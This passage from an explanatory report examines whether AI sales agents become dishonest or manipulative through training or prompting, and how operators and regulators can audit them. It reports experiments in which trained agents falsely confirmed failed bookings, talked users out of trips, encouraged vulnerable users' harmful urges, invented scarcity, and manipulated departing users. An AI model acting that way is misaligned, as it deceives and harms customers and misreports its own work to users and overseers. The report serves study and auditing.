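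It is less clear that dishonesty sold the products. In the first experiment, Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sales barely rose. Perhaps any further training on enthusiastic sales copy makes a model careless with facts. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen pitches would have tested this, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

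The sales gain carried over to people. When 38 participants compared pitches from the two versions of Llama, they preferred the trained model's in 56.2 percent of 925 choices. They chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, but did not spend any money.

### Simulated customers who don't walk away

The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* could not refuse to buy, because their instructions said they would purchase one of the two products. Most simulated customers have more freedom, but they still tend to be too easy to sell to.

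*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations. Chen took a sample of the conversations, stopped each one at several points, and asked a language model to write the customer's next message. Chen also used a language model to sort both the real and the simulated messages into stages such as resisting, considering and deciding.

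The simulation was close to reality for people who eventually paid, but it made non-buyers seem much too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of their messages and considered the offer in 21.9 percent, while simulated ones resisted in 13.5 percent and considered it in 40.1 percent. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", but the simulated one asked how much it cost.

The error was largest after sales pressure:

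| Agent's previous message | Real customers considering the offer | Simulated customers considering the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |

A simulation like this one can make $b_1/b_0$ look larger than it is. An agent trained on simulated interest could learn to press customers even if real ones respond by leaving. This is an inference, because Chen did not train an agent. It is weaker if the reward is a completed sale, because the simulated non-buyers were no more likely than the real ones to reach the point of deciding to buy.

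Telling the simulated customers that they could be impatient or uninterested did not solve the problem, because it made all of them more resistant, including those representing people who had paid. The model could play an uninterested customer but couldn't predict which customers would be uninterested. The results come from one service in one country, where parents may refuse more indirectly than shoppers elsewhere, and a language model assigned all the stages.

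Developers and researchers already train agents this way. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), for example, a seller agent trained by bargaining repeatedly with fixed buyer models, and it captured a growing share of the gains from trade.

### Training on users' approval

A company that doesn't train on sales may still train on users' ratings. In experiments by Williams and Carroll, simulated users gave a model's replies a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model to earn more approval. The starting model, Llama-3-8B, already had safety training.

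One setting closely resembles a sales agent's job. A user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the agent admitted the error. The agent was not prompted to mislead or dissuade users, but over a few rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

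The finding that a model can single out a vulnerable 2 percent of users came from a different setting, in which users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but the vulnerable ones approved when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The model recognised these users from character descriptions, which in the main experiment implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. A sales agent could learn the same distinction if a small group of anxious customers pays more readily when frightened.

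Williams and Carroll built the weakness into these users, so the experiment can't measure how many real people reward harmful replies, but it does show that training can find such people if they exist. The researchers saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all of these models date from 2024.

The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when these made up as much as three quarters of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round. In the booking setting, this stopped the agent from falsely confirming bookings, but the agent then more often talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

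The trained models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the scores did not change at all. A developer's safety tests also can't establish whether an operator's agent manipulates users, because the developer runs them before the operator trains the model further.

### Newer tests of training

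Two experiments from 2026 repeat parts of this work and reach different results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap, with the agent's own profit as the only reward. Training a seller lowered its score on the study's 0-to-4 honesty scale by up to 0.72 points and raised its prices. With one training method, the average price exceeded what the product was worth to the buyer.

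Bargaining is an unusual test of honesty, because people expect a seller to hide the lowest price they would accept. Untrained models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already scored only slightly above 1, the score for "misleading but technically true". The trained seller's higher prices came mostly from tougher offers rather than its messages. When the researchers removed the messages, it still got higher prices but closed far fewer deals.

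The second experiment used KnownLieBench. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which the company got the outcome it wanted. With a business goal in the prompt, the share of cases with a lie rose only from 51 to 52 percent, less than the evidence above would suggest. Training on conversations in which customers received what they were owed reduced the share to 40 percent.

This result counts against the idea that any training for profit makes an agent dishonest. But only 10 percent of the untrained model's conversations ended the way the company wanted, so there were few successful examples to learn from. The model also lied in half the cases before training, which left less room for an increase than in *Moloch's Bargain*. The researchers warn that longer or different training might have an effect.

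All the models in these training experiments are small, and nobody has published a comparable test on the largest commercial models. The experiments show that a reward can make an agent less honest without any instruction, but we can't use them to predict how often this happens in business.

### Separating the prompt from the training

An operator can test whether its training or its system prompt is responsible for its agent's behaviour. It runs both the original model and the version it has trained, each with its usual system prompt and with a neutral prompt that contains no sales goal. All four combinations get the same test conversations with hesitant customers. The table shows hypothetical results for the hotel, as the share of conversations in which the agent made up a shortage or a deadline.

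| | Neutral prompt | Hotel's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 6% |
| Model trained on bookings | 9% | 21% |

The hotel's prompt alone adds 4 points to the original model's rate of false claims, and training alone adds 7 points under the neutral prompt. Together they add 19 points, so the prompt has a stronger effect on the trained model. Rewriting the prompt would help, but 9 percent of conversations would still contain a false claim. If the original model had also scored 9 percent under the neutral prompt, the hotel's training would not be the cause, and the hotel would do better to choose another model.

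Most of the experiments cover only part of such a table. Jiang and colleagues changed only the prompt, so they can show what a goal does but not why some models follow it much more readily than others. El and Zou changed the training and kept the prompt, so they can rule out a new instruction as the cause. But their prompt asked for a pitch that would encourage customers to buy, so their results don't show what the trained models would do without a sales goal.

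A regulator could ask the hotel to test all four combinations, or ask for copies of both models and run the tests itself. The second option is safer, since a hotel that writes its own test conversations can choose easy ones.

### What operators can do

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. If an agent earns credit for a booking as soon as the customer pays, it benefits from pressuring customers even if they cancel the next morning. An operator can instead count only the bookings that remain after the cancellation period ends. This removes some of the incentive to pressure customers, but it doesn't help when a customer regrets booking a non-refundable room.

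The sales agent from Tannenbaum's company was trained on comparisons between replies from similar points in real conversations. Its developers trained it to prefer replies that came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, over those that came before the customer stalled or left. The training could therefore reward a reply that rushed a customer into a booking. The later field trial used a better measure, revenue minus refunds and cancellations.

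The developers also added 34,000 examples that taught the agent, for example, not to invent discounts or make claims missing from the catalogue, and to pass customers to a human on request. In the trial, the agent converted 21.6 percent more of the visitors who chatted with it than a general-purpose model did, while returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance. This is some evidence that training for sales need not lead to more false claims. But the evidence comes from the seller, and customers wouldn't complain about manipulation they didn't notice.

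Operators that train agents on simulated customers should check the simulations against real conversations, especially those in which the customer left without buying. Chen suggests using such conversations to train better simulations. Operators can also withhold facts about a customer's weaknesses from the agent unless it needs them to help, since the models Liu and colleagues tested used more unethical tactics when they had that information.

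Monitoring has to continue after deployment, because each round of training can change the agent even if the prompt stays the same. An operator could run the same set of test conversations before releasing each new version. The set should include many customers who are anxious, confused or short of money, because a random sample of real chats would contain few of them. Given what happened in the booking experiment, the tests should also check for milder tactics after the operator has trained the agent to avoid an obvious one.

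Software can help detect manipulation, but people need to check its results. KnownLieBench used an LLM judge to mark explicit pressure, such as deadlines and scarcity claims. The judge disagreed with human labels in about a third of cases, and KnownLieBench left this measure out of its results.

Companies that offer model training as a service could set limits too. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected their election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task. Banning all sales training would stop many harmless uses, but a provider could run a standard set of manipulation tests on the finished model before releasing it to the customer.

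Besides the system prompt, a regulator investigating the hotel should therefore request records showing which model the hotel started from, what the training rewarded, when each version went live and how it performed in tests. A small hotel that rents a ready-made agent may have none of these records, and the regulator would then have to get them from the supplier.

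## Does pressure change what customers buy?

Suppose the hotel learns that its agent invents shortages because its training rewarded bookings. Apart from the law, the hotel's reason to stop this depends on whether invented shortages fill rooms. Operators will give up a pressure tactic much more readily if it doesn't make them money.

A detector that counts pressure tactics measures harm to customers' decisions only if those tactics change what customers buy. If they don't, a regulator can still use the count to show that an agent lied, which may be illegal in itself, but not to work out how much money customers lost.

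Some people think pressuring customers is profitable. Others think honest selling earns as much, because customers resent pressure, cancel and don't come back. The experiments below test parts of each position. None of them randomly assigned real shoppers to either an honest agent or one that invented shortages, which would be the most direct test.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people took advice from GPT-4o. In the shopping scenarios, each participant read a ready-made request with a budget and rated four unbranded options, such as four fitness trackers, on a 10-point scale. One option suited the request. The others were a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order, an over-budget one with needless features, and one whose low price hid a costly subscription.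 Participants then talked with an agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

The researchers told one agent to give unbiased help. They gave a second agent a hidden objective that awarded 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular bad option and none if the participant preferred the best one. A third agent had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies.

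The odds that a participant would rate the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the second agent as with the neutral agent, and 8.0 times as high with the third. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as criticism at work, the odds were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high.

Readers will overestimate the effect if they take 5.2 times the odds to mean 5.2 times as many people. Suppose 20 percent of participants preferred the promoted option after talking to the neutral agent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 5.2 raises the share to about 57 percent, and multiplying them by 8 raises it to about 67 percent. Either increase would still be very large. But participants were rating products for an imaginary customer and bought nothing, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

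The list of strategies made no clear difference, so the hidden objective may have done most of the work.

Two experiments from 2026 also found large effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a smaller effect.

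*The Illusion of Choice* tested an assistant that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the assistant to reframe what it found, which lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 points. Only 60 percent of participants recognised the manipulation, even after the researchers disclosed it.

These results show that an agent's goal can change decisions a great deal, as does the book experiment, in which people chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the agent was told to persuade them. Neither shows how much pressure tactics contribute.

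### Whether more tactics work better

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to separating the goal from the tactics. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

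An LLM judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 percent from the model given only a goal. Yet participants who talked to the more manipulative version were not significantly more likely to change their opinion, sign a petition or donate.

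Across the three subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs. It made no significant difference in any of the six comparisons about what people did. The table shows the decisions that involved money, in which participants believed they were giving up or risking part of a real bonus.

| Decision | One-sided cards | Chat, goal only | Chat, told to manipulate |
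|---|---|---|---|
| Invest a bonus in the chosen funds | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Give up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Donate part of a bonus to a civic group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

The supplement trial most resembles a sale. The model instructed to manipulate sold to 11.0 percent of participants, and the model without that instruction sold to 9.9 percent. The difference is 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The true effect could therefore be zero, but it could also be more than 3 points. That would mean about a third more sales, which would matter to most shops, so the trial can't show that manipulation is worthless to a seller.

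The cards were also a hard baseline to beat. For the supplements, they were invented reviews that praised one product and criticised the other, which is itself a kind of social proof. Akbulut and colleagues did not test a neutral description.

Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on information from others. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The conversations were also about policy, so they are weak evidence of how shoppers respond to invented shortages.

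A detector's count of manipulative tactics is a poor measure of their effect. An agent that manipulates in 30 percent of its replies is not necessarily three times as harmful as one that does so in 10 percent. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an operator or auditor who measures a tactic's effect in one country can't assume it is the same elsewhere.

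### Keeping people who want to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* audited companion apps and found that many manipulate users who say goodbye. To test whether this works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then choose a farewell message. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

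| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

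Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. The hint about one more thing kept them by making them curious, while several of the others made them angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

Part of the effect may have little to do with manipulation, because "one more thing" invites a reply and a friendly goodbye does not. An innocent question, such as whether to save the chat, might also have kept people in the conversation longer, but the researchers did not test one.

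The participants also spent time, not money, so an agent that holds a hesitant shopper for another minute may still lose the sale. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. They also thought the company was more exposed to legal action. Needy and coercive replies did the most damage. Stated intentions may overstate what users would actually do.

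The most effective reply, a hint about one more thing, was also the least resented. Of the participants who kept chatting after it, 4 percent reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent of those whose companion grabbed their arm. A sales agent could similarly hint at a special offer as the customer leaves. If customers react the same way, investigators who rely on complaints will find the clumsy tactics but miss the most effective ones.

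### A field trial without invented shortages

Tannenbaum provides the most evidence from real shoppers. The trial ran on 100 websites in 14 industries, including furniture shops and hotels, from May to September 2026. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no sales agent, Tannenbaum's agent (Javo) or an agent built on GPT-5.2. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to human staff.

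On the 85 sites that take payments, Javo raised revenue per visitor, after refunds, by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Among visitors who used the chat, Javo sold to 11.26 percent and human staff to 11.20 percent. A conversation cost about 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

The trial prohibited both AI agents from using false scarcity or urgency, invented discounts or reviews, and confirmshaming. Auditors then read 5,000 conversations without knowing who had written the seller's side. They found false scarcity, false urgency or invented social proof in 0.01 percent of Javo's messages and 0.05 percent of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Based on the typical length of the chats, that is roughly one message from Javo and three from the GPT-5.2 agent, so the ban seems to have worked for both.

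The audit compared claims with each site's own data. One example it gives of a violation is saying "Only 2 rooms left" when 14 are available. But the published rate covers only false claims, so it would not include the hotel agent's remark about putting a worry behind you. It would also leave out pushing a customer who had clearly said no, which the auditors labelled separately.

Other outcomes did not get worse with Javo. The return rate was 4.0 percent with Javo and 4.1 percent with no agent. The cancellation rate was 11.9 percent compared with 12.2 percent, and there were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors compared with 0.20.

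Javo's advantage over the GPT-5.2 agent may have come from ordinary sales skill. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82 percent of conversations, compared with 61 percent for the other agent. It also resolved an objection in 60 percent of conversations, compared with 39 percent. These habits were not assigned at random, so they may not explain the advantage.

These results warrant caution because Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in Javo and claims no independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval. Many of the websites also came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies.

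Javo earned 10.0 percent more per visitor than no agent and 16.9 percent more than the GPT-5.2 agent. Taken at face value, this means that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6 percent less than no agent, although it had the same interface, product data and tools as Javo. This difference also needs an explanation.

The trial compared honest agents with each other, with human staff and with no agent. If its numbers are right, an agent can raise revenue without inventing shortages, but the trial did not test whether inventing them would have raised revenue further.

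The closest test to that comparison used simulated customers. Tannenbaum tested a version of Javo trained without the examples that discourage false claims. It scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling, compared with 7.01 for the normal version, a difference within the margin of error. It was much worse at following store policy, completing 58 percent of tasks compared with 73 percent. Because simulated customers tend to be too easy to sell to, this is only weak evidence that honesty does little to reduce sales.

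### Urgency and regret at a matchmaking service

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an LLM judge's scores for sales conversations are related to payment. It uses records of which customers paid on a Chinese matchmaking platform, which sells memberships for 469 to 1,688 yuan to parents acting on behalf of their adult children.

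The judge read 60 conversations with human sales staff, 25 of which led to a payment, and scored seven qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the scores with the payments using a rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the customer needed, 0.35 for pacing (knowing when to press on and when to pause), and 0.02 for remembering what the customer had said. After the researchers controlled for the length of the conversation, each extra point for pacing was associated with about three times the odds of a payment.

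This somewhat supports the view that patient selling works. However, the judge read the customers' replies as well as the seller's. An eager customer gives the seller few refusals to ignore, so almost any seller will look well paced. The scores may therefore partly measure how willing the customer was to buy.

In the 10 conversations the researchers examined, the platform's AI agent pushed customers much harder than the human staff did. In 6 of them, it kept selling after the customer had refused at least three times. In 7, it sent a sympathetic message immediately followed by a purchase link. None of the 10 customers reached the point of buying. But the researchers had picked these conversations because the customers were highly engaged, so they aren't a fair comparison with the human staff.

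The human staff also used pressure, and in the successful conversations all of them used scarcity to create urgency when the discussion turned to price. Some buyers were elderly parents with little experience of digital services who bought on impulse late at night. Half of the successful conversations showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43 percent included a mention of a refund.

The study can't establish that urgency sold the memberships or caused the regret, because it had no group of successful sellers who didn't use urgency. Some parents may have lost trust because the service found no suitable match. The payment records did not cover refunds, so a mention of a refund doesn't show that anyone received one.

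In the study, the judge's pacing score penalised urgency only if the seller also ignored a refusal, so a seller could invent a deadline at the right moment, make the sale and score well. An operator that used these scores to choose between agents might reward conversations that customers later regret.

### Whether pressure pays

Mathur and colleagues found fake timers and stock messages on many shopping websites. This is some evidence that pressure is profitable, because companies that compete on sales would have little reason to keep a tactic that loses money. But a business may copy a tactic from its competitors without testing it, or test only immediate sales and so never learn how many customers don't return.

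They can also point out that honesty sometimes reduces sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut loan renewals by more than 79.7 percent. Chatbots were far less familiar then, and both of Tannenbaum's agents said that they were AI. Still, a seller can't assume that customers will buy more from an honest agent.

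But Tannenbaum also cites a field experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) on a large retail platform, in which a generative-AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent compared with no service, without worsening return rates or ratings. This is a second sign that a useful agent can increase sales without increasing regret, though it doesn't show how a more aggressive agent would have performed.

Both positions can be right over different periods. The hotel's average profit from each hesitant customer is

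$$V = b\,(1 - c)\,(m + f)$$

Here $b$ is the share who book, $c$ is the share of bookings that customers cancel, $m$ is the profit on the first stay and $f$ is the average profit from later stays.

Suppose an honest agent gets bookings from 20 percent of hesitant customers, and 5 percent of those bookings are canceled. An agent that invents shortages gets bookings from 30 percent, and 20 percent of those are canceled. If each completed stay earns $40, then counting only the first stay, the honest agent earns $7.60 per hesitant customer and the dishonest agent earns $9.60. The dishonest agent would earn less only if more than about 37 percent of its bookings were canceled.

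Now suppose that guests of the honest agent bring in another $60 each from later stays, while guests who felt rushed bring in $20. The honest agent then earns $19.00 and the high-pressure agent $14.40. These figures are invented, but they show how a hotel that looks only at bookings, or even at bookings minus cancellations, could choose the less profitable agent.

They also show where honesty is least likely to be profitable. A hotel near an airport may see most of its guests only once, so $f$ is close to zero whatever its agent does. If its rooms are non-refundable, $c$ is close to zero too. Pressure is then profitable whenever it raises bookings, unless customers complain publicly or a regulator intervenes.

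The evidence better supports the limited claim that an agent can sell well without lying. It doesn't support the stronger claim that pressure is never profitable. Regulators would be unwise to expect competition to eliminate pressure tactics, particularly at businesses that customers use only once.

### What an audit should track besides sales

An audit needs several outcomes, because each one misses some of the harm.

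| Outcome | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, returns and cancellations | Customers who changed their minds | Non-refundable purchases |
| Refund requests, including refused ones | Regret that the terms of sale would hide | People who don't bother to ask |
| Complaints and disputed card payments | Customers who noticed the pressure and resented it | Tactics that customers didn't notice |
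| A survey a week or more after the purchase | Regret that never became a complaint | People who don't answer |
| Repeat purchases | Lasting damage to trust | Businesses that customers use once |
| Sales messages after a clear refusal | Pressure on people who didn't buy | Pressure before any refusal |

The survey needs the most care because customers can't regret a deception they don't know about. A hotel that finds false claims about room availability in its logs should tell the affected guests how many rooms were free and ask whether they would still have booked. It could also offer to cancel their bookings without charge. Whether guests accept is better evidence than their survey answers, and the offer repairs some of the harm.

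An auditor should also look separately at customers who mentioned money trouble, distress or confusion. If an agent pressures only 2 percent of its customers, a sharp rise in their cancellations will barely change the overall rate. Late-night purchases are also worth checking separately, given what happened at the matchmaking service.

Auditors need a baseline to interpret any of these outcomes. A 12 percent cancellation rate may be normal for one hotel and alarming for another. The best comparison comes from randomly assigning customers to two versions of the agent. In Tannenbaum's trial, visitors saw the same greeting and wrote their first message before either model had replied, so the model could not affect who used the chat. This design lets an auditor fairly compare only the visitors who used the chat, so those who ignored it don't dilute the results.

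An operator can test the effect of pressure by removing something its agent already does. Nobody should invent shortages for such a test. If the hotel's agent truthfully tells hesitant customers that few rooms are left, the hotel could withhold that message from a random half of them for a month and compare bookings, cancellations and regret in the two groups.

If 200 people in each group answered the survey, and 10 percent of one group regretted booking compared with 20 percent of the other, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. If the messages raised both bookings and regret, the hotel would know that even its true statements were pushing some people to book rooms they didn't want.
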